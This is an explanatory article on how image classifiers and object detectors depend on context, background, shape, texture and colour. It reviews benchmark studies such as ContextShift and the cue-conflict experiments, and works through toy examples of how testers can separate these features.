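A classifier that ignores context loses information that can help it recognise unclear objects. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, trained 340 classifiers on objects pasted onto coloured or photographic backgrounds. One test paired clear objects with random backgrounds, and another put blurred or otherwise degraded objects on their usual backgrounds. Classifiers that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.88 on the two datasets. Ying and colleagues recommend giving the object a large weight and the context a small one, so that context acts as a tie-breaker.

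Probability theory supports this advice. Suppose a distant white disc looks equally like a frisbee and a plate. If frisbees outnumber plates by nine to one in parks, such a disc in a park has a 90% chance of being a frisbee, and a detector should use that information. Now suppose the disc is close enough to show a lip, and a frisbee is 1,000 times as likely as a plate to look like this. On a dinner table, where plates might outnumber frisbees by 100 to one, the odds are still ten to one that the disc is a frisbee. This calculation assumes that the location of a frisbee or plate doesn't affect how it looks.

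A usable rule is that context may raise the detector's confidence in an object, but the detector must still find a clearly visible object when that context is absent, and must not report an object from context alone. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues set a similar goal for classifiers in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*. A classifier should recognise skis without a person, and do no worse when a person is present.

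Two simplified frisbee detectors illustrate the rule. Let v be the share of the disc's core features that is visible, from 0 to 1, and let c be 1 if the scene is a park with people and 0 if it is an empty car park. The object-led detector scores a scene as σ(8v + 2c − 5) and the context-led detector as σ(4v + 6c − 5), where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both report a frisbee if the score exceeds 0.5.

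| Image | Object-led score | Context-led score |
|---|---|---|
| clear disc, park | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| no disc, car park | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| half-hidden disc, park | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| half-hidden disc, car park | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| clear disc, car park | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| no disc, park | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The object-led detector uses context to find the half-hidden disc in the park, which the rule allows. The context-led detector breaks the rule twice, by missing a clear disc in the car park and by reporting a disc in the park when none is there.

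"Clearly visible" also needs a definition. A developer could crop objects out of photographs, show each crop to five people, and apply the rule only to objects that at least four of them name correctly. This would exclude most of the tiny objects, which people also need context to recognize.

Some classifiers clearly fall short of the rule. The classifier in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) usually scored images with only the context higher than images with only the object. More recent results are less extreme. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 classifiers and found that removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. Six representative models averaged 13.3% accuracy when given only the background. *ContextShift* (2026) likewise describes context as both helping detectors and biasing them.

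A classifier can be made to rely less on spurious features with little loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues retrained only the final layer of five classifiers, using the 100 training images per class with the weakest spurious features. The accuracy gap between images with strong and weak spurious features shrank by 10 to 20 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points.

### Features that always occur together

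The two toy detectors agree on the first two images in the table, just as the hull and water networks agreed on boats afloat and cars on dry roads. If a dataset contained only these two kinds of image, v would always equal c, and both scores would equal σ(10v − 5), because 8 + 2 and 4 + 6 are both 10. The data would therefore determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is divided between the disc and the park.

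The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a learning problem underspecified when several features would each allow perfect accuracy on the training set. The right feature depends on how people intend to use the network.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The classifiers favoured simple cues such as colour, a tendency called simplicity bias. This gives testers a reason to suspect colour first, but it doesn't establish which features a particular detector uses.

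To find out which features a detector uses, a tester needs images in which the features occur separately. For the toy detectors, one image of a clear disc in a car park is enough. A score of 0.95 is σ(8 − 5) = σ(3), so the disc's weight must be 8, while a score of 0.27 is σ(4 − 5) = σ(−1), so the weight must be 4. A real network combines its features in far more complicated ways, so testers need many such images.

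Some datasets contain natural exceptions. Wang and colleagues find them, such as otters on land, by sorting the images in each class by how strongly the class's spurious features appear. But exceptions can be rare. Singh and colleagues counted 2,209 images of skis with a person in the COCO-Stuff dataset and only 29 without. Exceptions may also differ from the other images in more than the missing spurious features. Wang and colleagues note that cigarette lighters are much easier to see in the images without the usual spurious features, so a classifier might do well on those images for that reason.

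An intervention avoids this problem by changing one feature and leaving the rest of the photograph alone. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) adds or removes objects in COCO images to create four groups, which contain both the main object and its usual companion, only the main object, only the companion, or neither. If the main object is a frisbee and the companion is a dog, comparing images of both with images of only the frisbee would show how much the dog contributes when the frisbee is visible. Comparing images of only the dog with images of neither would show whether a dog alone can produce the frisbee label.

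The edit can introduce a new feature. The 2021 method removes an object by filling its box with grey, and a detector might miss the frisbee because of the grey rectangle rather than because the dog is gone. Testers can check this by placing a grey rectangle of the same size over an empty patch of grass at the same distance from the frisbee.

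## Changing the background and measuring missed objects

Background replacement removes all of the context around an object, whereas taking a dog out of a frisbee photograph removes only part of it. The tester keeps the object, replaces everything around it, and compares the detections before and after. If a detector finds a boat on a lake but misses the same boat in front of a forest, the lake helped to produce the first detection.

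The tester cuts the object out along its outline, softens its edge and pastes the object onto a new background. The tester then runs the detector on the original and edited images with the same confidence threshold and counts the objects it misses in each. False detections need a separate count because the new background can cause them, for example when the detector reports a boat on an empty lake.

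Studies often report missed objects as a percentage change, which can mislead if the original miss rate isn't given. If a detector misses 10 of 100 boats in the original photographs and 25 on new backgrounds, missed objects rise by 150%, but the share of boats it finds falls from 90% to 75%.

### The ContextShift benchmark

*ContextShift*, a benchmark from June 2026, applies this procedure to five detectors: the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-pass YOLO26M, and the transformer-based Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE. The test images come from 4,952 COCO photographs.

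The stored dataset has 131,885 images, of which 24,121 are unaltered originals for comparison. In some of the altered images, the background is a single colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise, while all the annotated objects stay in place. In others, one object is moved, rotated or resized, and an inpainting network fills the gap. The team made the images with natural backgrounds separately, during the tests.

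The table gives averages over the five detectors. "AP kept" is the AP on the altered images divided by the AP on the originals. The plain-background rows count all objects, while the other rows count only the altered object.

| Change | Missed objects | False detections | AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour background | +13% | −41% | 95% |
| Gradient background | +20% | −37% | 91% |
| Noise background | +32% | −52% | 82% |
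| Object moved | +16% | −20% | 94% |
| Object enlarged | −9% | +5% | 105% |
| Object shrunk | +106% | −18% | 81% |
| Object rotated | +94% | +6% | 57% |

Plain backgrounds hurt detection less than one might expect. YOLO26M missed 2.7% fewer objects than usual on single-colour backgrounds. But these images still contain context. For example, a person standing next to a frisbee stays in the picture when the park behind them is replaced.

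Rotation and shrinking had the largest effects, but they are weak evidence about context because they also alter the object. A shrunken car has fewer pixels, and a car on its side looks different even without a road. Moving an object doesn't change its appearance, and it raised missed objects by only 16%. Rotating the whole photograph would be a useful comparison because the object would be at the same unusual angle but still fit its surroundings.

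### Matching objects with scenes

For natural backgrounds, the team used Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. To measure how well an object o matches a scene p, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / (−log₂ P(o, p))

P(o) is the share of all images that contain the object, P(p) is the share that show the scene, and P(o, p) is the share with both. Suppose 10% of images contain a dog, 2% show a park, and 0.8% show a dog in a park. If dogs were equally common in all scenes, only 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% of images would show a dog in a park. The actual share is four times as high, and log₂ 4 = 2. Dividing this 2 by −log₂ 0.008 ≈ 6.97 gives an NPMI of about 0.29.

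An NPMI of 0 means the object and scene appear together as often as chance predicts, a negative value means they appear together less often than that, and 1 means they always appear together. If only 0.05% of images showed a dog in a park, the NPMI would be −0.18. In the team's data, pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with zen gardens.

The team didn't have annotated objects for Places365, so they counted the objects that another detector, YOLO-World, found there. If YOLO-World relies on context, it may report too many pizzas in pizzerias and too few in gardens. The scores correlate with ones computed from each of the five tested detectors (0.68 to 0.78), but those detectors could share the same bias. NPMI also doesn't measure whether a particular composite looks right, so a car pasted onto the sky above a street gets the same score as one on the road.

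### More missed objects, but similar AP

The main test used 1,079 photographs, each containing a single annotated object. The team pasted each object onto 30 backgrounds, ranging from very unlikely to very likely scenes.

| Detector | Missed objects | False detections | AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | 81% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | 87% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | 93% |
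| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | 89% |

All five detectors missed many more objects. They also made fewer false detections, but the team had chosen backgrounds without any detectable objects, so there was less for the detectors to mislabel.

The size of the increase depends on how the test is set up. In a second test, which used all 4,952 photographs and measured one randomly chosen object in each, missed objects rose by 24% to 72%. When the team arranged backgrounds by how often the object and scene appeared together in COCO captions, the change ranged from −15% to +23%, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than on the originals. When the team arranged them by a meaningless score based on the spelling of the object and scene names, missed objects rose by 40% to 126%. The figure of 90% to 227% therefore describes one mix of scenes and isn't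 a general measure of how much detectors need context.

Much of the loss does not show up in AP. YOLO26M kept 93% of its AP even though its missed objects rose by 159%. AP depends on both missed objects and false detections, so fewer false detections can offset more missed objects.

Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 boats in the original photographs and makes 10 false detections, spread evenly through the confidence ranking. Precision is about 0.9 up to a recall of 0.9, and AP is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On new backgrounds, the detector finds 81 boats and makes no false detections. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.81, so AP is still 0.81, even though the number of missed boats has almost doubled from 10 to 19.

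*Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025) makes the same point about underwater detectors, that different precision-recall curves can have the same AP despite very different errors. AP can also stay the same when false detections increase. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes a detector that finds the only object in an image and then reports it repeatedly with full confidence. Its AP stays at 100%, because false detections that come after recall has reached its maximum don't lower AP. One remedy is to count each type of error separately. *TIDE* (2020) uses six types, including missed objects, duplicates and boxes on empty background.

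Reporting missed objects separately can also distinguish detectors that look equally robust. On COCO-O, a test set with paintings, cartoons and sketches, the detectors lost almost the same share of their AP, between 49.6% and 50.8%. But in the test on all 4,952 photographs, their missed objects increased by anywhere from 24% to 72%.

### Missing boxes or low confidence?

A detector can miss an object because it draws a box around the object but gives the box too little confidence, or because it produces no suitable box. Lowering the confidence threshold can fix only the first problem.

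*ContextShift* separated the two by looking for candidate boxes, which overlap the object with an IoU of at least 0.5 and have a confidence of at least 0.01. It measured how many objects lost all their candidates on a new background and, for objects with a candidate in both images, how much the highest confidence changed. The table divides the object-background pairs into five equal groups by NPMI.

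| NPMI | Objects with a candidate | Confidence of remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In the least compatible scenes, 22.5% fewer objects had a candidate, while confidence fell by only 3.3% for objects that had one. Lowering the confidence threshold in steps from 0.50 to 0.01 recovered some of the missed objects, but a large gap remained.

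The test doesn't perfectly separate missing boxes from low confidence. If a box's confidence falls from 0.6 to 0.005, it no longer counts as a candidate, so the test records a missing box even though the detector drew one. The confidence figures also cover only the objects that kept a candidate, which are probably the easier ones. The test does show that many objects lost nearly all of their support at once instead of falling just below the threshold. On plain backgrounds, the gap between the two measures was much smaller. Noise reduced the number of objects with a candidate by 8.4% and confidence by 6.3%.

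Detectors did best when the object and background were moderately compatible, and worse when compatibility was low or high. The poor results in unlikely scenes fit the idea that detectors use context. The drop in very likely scenes is harder to explain, but the team suggests that detectors learn how an object looks in its normal surroundings, including its size, lighting and position, and that a pasted object does not match what they learned. A car on a street, for example, should be on the road and roughly as large as the other cars. The selection of backgrounds without detectable objects might also contribute, because a kitchen with none is unusual.

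### Are the pasted images to blame?

Pasted objects often look odd. They may have hard edges, the wrong lighting or no shadow, and a detector might miss them because of these flaws rather than the change of scene.

The team tested this by repeating the experiment with five levels of blending, starting with plain copy and paste. The strongest level trimmed the object's edge by two pixels, softened it, adjusted the object's brightness by up to 30% to match the background, and blurred the object slightly. The size of the loss varied, but all five levels showed the same pattern across compatible and incompatible scenes.

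The table of candidate boxes also helps to answer the objection. If cutting and pasting did equal damage in every scene, it could account for at most the 3.6% loss in the middle group, and the scene would have to account for about 19 of the 22.5 percentage points lost in the least compatible group. But the damage may be unequal, because a sunlit zebra stands out more in a dark corridor than in a field, and none of the blending methods adds shadows or corrects perspective. Pasting each object back into its own photograph would be a useful control, since it would measure the effect of cutting and pasting alone, but none of the five versions does this.

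The team also looked for the pattern in unaltered photographs. They used a scene classifier to label 4,952 COCO photographs, which gave 36,335 object-scene pairs, and again sorted the pairs into five groups by NPMI. The detectors did best on the middle group. In the least compatible group, AP was 23% to 35% lower than in the middle group and missed objects were 29% to 66% higher, depending on the detector. In the most compatible group, AP was 6% to 14% lower and missed objects were 8% to 23% higher.

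This rules out pasting as the only cause of the pattern. It doesn't prove that the scene is the cause, because objects in unlikely scenes could be smaller or more often hidden, and some of the five groups may contain more of the classes that are hard to detect in any scene. The pasted images control for these differences, although they look artificial. Since the real photographs show the same pattern, context probably has a real effect, but its size remains uncertain.

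### Retraining on altered images

Detectors may learn to rely on context because objects and scenes usually appear together, so training on images that separate them should reduce that reliance. The team retrained YOLO26M on the 118,000 COCO training photographs, with and without about 11,000 altered images. They made eight versions, each with one kind of change, such as new natural backgrounds, rotated objects or noise backgrounds.

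On 990 ordinary photographs, all eight versions missed 9% to 22% fewer objects than the version without altered images. AP rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904. For every version, however, AP and the number of missed objects per photograph add up to exactly 1. This suggests that the test scored one object per photograph and that AP was the share of objects found, with no penalty for false detections. The retrained detectors also produced 22% to 36% more boxes, and it's unclear how many of those were correct.

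Replacing backgrounds in the training images helped only slightly on new natural backgrounds, where the detector kept 38.5% of its AP, compared with 34.6% without altered training images. Both figures are far below the 93% in the earlier table, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Training on rotated objects helped much more with rotation, raising the share of AP kept on rotated objects from 59% to 82%.

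The paper also reports that training with new backgrounds improved results on the other kinds of change by 11.3 percentage points. However, this figure compares the retrained detector's average over four tests with the original's average over five, and the extra test was the one with new backgrounds, by far the hardest. On the same four tests, the improvement is about 0.75 points. Altered training images seem useful in general, but these results give little evidence that they make a detector much less dependent on an object's surroundings.

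### Street scenes in different weather

Detectors for cars often have to work in places or weather that their training images don't cover. In *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) tested whether dependence on the background contributes to the resulting errors. They cut vehicles, people and other foreground objects out of street photographs and pasted them onto random backgrounds, repeating this six times with new backgrounds.

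The table shows AP (from 0 to 100, at an IoU threshold of 0.5) for two detectors with ResNet-50 backbones, both trained on Cityscapes, a collection of city street scenes. One had ordinary training, while the other, ALDI++, also trained on foggy images to adapt to fog. KITTI is a separate collection of driving photographs.

| Test images | Ordinary training: original | Ordinary training: random background | ALDI++: original | ALDI++: random background |
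|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 67.6 | 44.5 | 70.1 | 48.0 |
| Cityscapes with fog | 57.1 | 34.6 | 67.5 | 43.2 |
| Cityscapes with rain | 58.7 | 29.1 | 69.8 | 38.2 |
| KITTI | 46.3 | 41.4 | 48.0 | 34.0 |

Adapting to fog worked, since ALDI++ lost far less AP in fog and rain than the ordinary detector did. But it still lost a lot when the street was removed. On KITTI, it did slightly better than the ordinary detector on the original photographs and worse on random backgrounds. It may have learned more about both foggy streets and foggy cars. The results on random backgrounds often varied by five points or more between repetitions, so the difference on KITTI is only suggestive.

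Son and colleagues also removed the background without pasting anything, by setting the network's activations in an early layer to zero over all the pixels of one background class, such as the road. On Cityscapes test images, this caused a significant loss of at least 8% of detections for 7 of the 88 combinations of object and background class with the ordinary detector, and for 17 with ALDI++. Removing the road did more damage than removing the sky, especially for small vehicles.

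Another experiment kept the activations on the object and in a limited part of the background, and set the rest to zero. A heatmap of the areas that supported the detection determined which background to keep. With the least background, the ordinary detector lost 62% of its detections on the Cityscapes test images, and the loss fell to 10% and then 2% as more background was restored. This gradual recovery is stronger evidence than a single comparison. However, a car surrounded by zeros is as unnatural inside the network as a badly pasted car is in a photograph, and the artificial edge may cause some of the loss.

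A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2025), changed the network instead of the training images. Convolutional networks often use pooling, which replaces each small patch of a feature map with a single value, usually the largest. At the edge of a car, that value may come from the road. Mask pooling instead averages only the car's values or only the road's values, depending on which covers more of the patch. This raised AP on random backgrounds from 43.1 to 59.8, and on the original photographs from 65.4 to 73.6.

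The method needs the outline of every object during use as well as training. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the location information in the outlines. When the researchers enlarged the outlines by about 20%, AP on the original photographs fell to 53.8, well below that of the ordinary network. A detector in a car would have to find accurate outlines before it could detect any objects.

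### Small and off-centre objects

Both networks and people rely more on context when an object is small. In the *ContextShift* tests, the number of small objects with a candidate box fell by 22.0% when the background was noise, compared with 8.4% for objects of all sizes.

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) studied how object size affects image classifiers. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps, and pasted the objects back at three sizes, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The background was either the object's own photograph or a random one. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five classifiers they tested, which scored 85.9% on ordinary photographs.

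| Object's share of the image | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

A random background lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points when the centred object filled a quarter of the image, and by 39 points when it filled a sixteenth. Moving the object into the corner lowered accuracy less, by between 3 and 10 points. The experiment also includes objects pasted back into their own photographs, a control that the ContextShift blending tests lack, though the filled gap and the object's new size still make these images look odd.

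These numbers probably overstate the problem for detectors. If a tiny dog appears on a volleyball court, a classifier might understandably answer "volleyball", whereas a detector can label the dog and the ball separately. The researchers also pasted the whole rectangle around each object, which kept some of its original background, and they pasted it in only one corner.

Fatima and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from every combination of size, position and background. Its accuracy on the smallest objects in the corner of a random background rose from 6.8% to 54.5%. The test images were made the same way as the training images, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with pasted objects. Even so, the classifier learned features of small objects that its earlier training hadn't required.

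### A seal detector that passes the background test

A detector can do well on new backgrounds and still use the wrong features. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a YOLOv9 detector trained to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They selected 44 photographs in which the detector had found seals with a confidence of at least 0.40, and placed the seals from each on 15 new backgrounds, including deserts, offices and cities.

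The detector lost the seals in only 42 of the 660 new images (6.4%), but it lost them in 32% of the images with beach backgrounds. When the researchers replaced the seals with ice or water in the original photographs, the detector detected nothing in 36 of the 44. It therefore mostly met both location requirements, which were to detect seals outside their usual surroundings and not to detect them from the surroundings alone.

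The researchers then used an image generator to replace the seals with boats. The generator produced a plausible boat in 20 of the 44 photographs, and the detector labelled 10 of these boats as seals. It probably relied on some contour or texture that boats share with seals. The background test could not have revealed this weakness, because it kept each seal's shape, texture and colour together. With only 20 boats, the error rate is uncertain, and the generator may have left traces of the seals.

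## Testing whether shape, texture or colour carries the label

A detector can look at the right object but rely on the wrong property of it, as the seal detector's confusion of boats with seals suggests. Shape, texture and colour normally appear together, so researchers have separated them by combining the shape of one class with the texture of another, or by removing one property at a time. Nearly all of this work is on image classifiers, and the two approaches have produced conflicting results.

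### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) showed images such as a cat with elephant skin to both people and classifiers. They defined shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, and texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same throughout a region, so a picture filled with bottles counts as a bottle texture.

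They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 texture pictures, three per category. They used only pictures that all four of their ImageNet classifiers labelled correctly. A style-transfer program then merged objects with textures. It preserves the network activations that record where things are in the object photograph, and matches the texture picture's statistics on which patterns occur together, regardless of position. This produced 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They didn't count the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

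Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The table includes only answers that matched either the shape or the texture category.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos et al. (2019) concluded that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, and attributed this to the training data rather than the architecture. To test this, they redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. When shape and texture indicated different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the class that matched the shape 81% of the time.

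A higher shape score doesn't prove that a network recognises whole shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that the decisions of a ResNet-50 trained on restyled images still came from small, texture-rich patches.

### Faults in the images and answer buttons

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes three faults in this experiment. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of shape, so any of the three could have produced an answer that matched the texture category. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the image than the shape did. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

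The same network can count as texture-biased or shape-biased depending on how much texture surrounds the object. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), a ResNet-50 chose the shape 21% of the time on the original images. Masking the texture outside the object raised this to 66%, and shrinking the object to half its size as well raised it to 88%.

Many of the images are also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. Their agreement on the textures was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 on a cleaner set of images that the team made. With all the ImageNet classes as possible outputs, convolutional classifiers got the shape right in only 4% of the original images and the texture right in 21%.

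The usual score hides such failures because it counts only the images where the network names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets a shape score of 80%, the same as one that names them in 80% and 20%. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on the cleaner images and 0.77 on the original ones. But Kim and colleagues chose 20 classes with an especially distinctive shape or texture, so 0.49 may not hold for other classes.

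Researchers still use the conflict test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reported that standard classifiers mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape, and that language-guided training shifted them towards shape.

### Removing one property at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead altered 800 ordinary photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost.

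To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into equal tiles and shuffled them. In a three-by-three grid, each tile is about 75 pixels wide and can hold a whole dog's head, so shuffling mainly disrupts the overall (global) shape. In a six-by-six grid, the tiles are about 37 pixels wide, and shuffling also breaks up the parts (local shape).

To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving most weight to those of a similar colour. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on a rough hull, followed by 0.9 and 0.9 in the sky. An ordinary blur that averages each pixel with its two neighbours changes the last hull pixel to 0.53 and smears the edge. A bilateral filter gives the sky pixel almost no weight and changes the hull pixel to about 0.35. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale.

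They then checked how selective the changes were. They measured texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and the amount of fine detail. They measured shape by how closely the edges and brightness gradients matched those in the original. The table gives the average for each property, where 1 means unchanged.

| Change | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
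| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled tiles (six by six) | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotated tiles (six by six) | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The bilateral filter was the best compromise for removing texture, but it left about half of the texture in place. For the main experiment, 20 people also classified the images, this time clicking on category names instead of icons. The next table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and classifiers kept after each change.

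| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. Training matters a lot, since ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy with one training recipe and 62% with another. But modern training doesn't always help, since EfficientNet kept only 24%. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people.

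Some of the loss comes from the editing itself, because shuffling adds straight lines where the tiles meet. The team drew the same lines on unshuffled photographs as a control. With an eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, the figures were 55% and 34%, so the lines could explain about two thirds of its loss. Modern training includes images with erased or pasted rectangles, which may have made that network less sensitive to such edits.

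The results also depend on what counts as a correct answer. The team required the correct category to have a probability above 0.5. When they required only that it be the most probable category, the score without local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2. The stricter rule is closer to how a detector discards boxes below a confidence threshold.

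Texture matters more when the classes are similar. Fur might be needed to tell two dog breeds apart even if it may not be needed to tell a dog from a boat. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, reducing texture lowered accuracy to an average of 62% of its original value, while disrupting local shape lowered it to an average of 24%. The zebra, spider's web and stone wall classes depended unusually little on local shape, so a specification for zebras should probably count stripes as a core feature.

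### Comparing equal amounts of damage

The filter left 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling left 18% of the shape. Shuffling therefore removed more of the feature it targeted, which may partly explain why it reduced accuracy more.

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this. They described each image by simple, hand-designed statistics and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. An edit's damage is 1 − J(edited)/J(original), so if J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. They then compared Gaussian blur, which reduces texture, with a smooth distortion that bends the object's shape without cutting it into tiles.

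All five convolutional classifiers tested, including ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, kept less accuracy under blur, which removes texture, than under equal damage to shape. This suggests that the classifiers depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

The new result is inconclusive, because Jiang and colleagues changed the edits as well as matching their strength. Blur also weakens edges, so some of the loss may come from damage to shape. The hand-designed statistics may differ from the features the networks use. The ranking of shape and texture depends on the choice of edits, so a tester should try several edits at several strengths before drawing a conclusion.

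The evidence on colour is more consistent. Jiang and colleagues found that removing colour reduced the accuracy of each of ten classifiers less than blur or distortion did. It also left all four texture and shape measures almost unchanged, but that result is nearly guaranteed because Burgert and colleagues define these measures on greyscale images. Removing colour can also hide a shape. A red frisbee on equally bright green grass disappears in greyscale, so a detector may miss it because the outline is gone rather than because the detector relies on the colour itself.

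### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 trained separately on five medical and five satellite datasets. Because the datasets had different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and the original accuracy scored 1. For example, a two-class network that falls from 90% to 60% accuracy keeps (60 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 25%, of its performance above chance.

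The medical classifiers depended more on colour than those for ordinary photographs, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Relying on colour can be legitimate, for example when a blood-cell classifier uses the stain. Reducing texture lowered performance moderately on tissue and blood-cell images, but little on retina and skin images. Of the three groups, the satellite classifiers depended most on texture, and they also used colour. This makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas, which have characteristic patterns but no fixed outline.

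### Preference and dependence

The cue-conflict test measures which property decides the label when two properties indicate different labels. The removal test measures how much performance drops when one property is missing. A network can label images by texture in the cue-conflict test and still perform well when texture is removed.

Two hypothetical networks, A and B, distinguish elephants from cats. The variable s is 1 for an elephant's shape, −1 for a cat's and 0 if the shape is unrecognisable, and t takes the same values for texture. Network A computes its elephant score as σ(2s + 3t) and network B as σ(s + 1.2t), with σ as in the earlier examples. The cat score is 1 minus the elephant score.

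| Image | Network A's elephant score | Network B's elephant score |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary elephant | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| elephant shape without texture | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| elephant texture without shape | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| cat shape with elephant texture | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Both networks label the cat with elephant skin "elephant", so the conflict test gives both a texture preference of 100%. If a label counts only when its score is at least 0.8, network A still recognises the elephant when either its texture or its shape is removed, while network B fails in both cases. The removal test distinguishes the two networks, although it could wrongly suggest that texture is unimportant to network A.

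The test must match the requirement. If a frisbee detector must work without colour cues, the tester can convert the disc to greyscale and require the same detection. This test doesn't show how the detector behaves when colour is misleading. If the detector must also ignore a colour typical of another object, the tester has to paint the disc that colour so that it conflicts with the disc's other features.

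To check that texture alone never produces the label, the tester must remove the shape and require the label to disappear. Network A fails this test with a score of 0.95. Burgert and colleagues ran a related test on ordinary photographs, removing two properties at once. Their classifiers kept the most accuracy with only shape, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour.

### Measurements on detectors

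Few measurements of this kind exist for detectors. The largest study, *Trapped in texture bias?* (Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), tested 68 models on COCO photographs restyled after random paintings. Most were instance-segmentation models, which detect objects and also outline them. The AP figures below are based on how well those outlines overlap the annotated ones. The models date from about 2021 or earlier.

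The team increased the strength of the new style in steps. The program slightly damaged the images even at zero strength, so those images serve as a control. The table shows the average share of their original AP that the models kept.

| Restyled area | Zero strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 58% | 18% |
| Objects only | 72% | 47% |
| Objects only, large objects | 87% | 56% |
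| Background only, large objects | 96% | 101% |

When only the objects changed, the models lost 53% of their AP: 28 points from the processing and 25 from the new style. The style also changes colour, but this probably explains little of the loss, because most of the colour change was complete at a strength of 0.3, while AP on the restyled objects stayed fairly constant up to 0.5. For small objects, the processing did so much damage that the test provides little evidence about texture.

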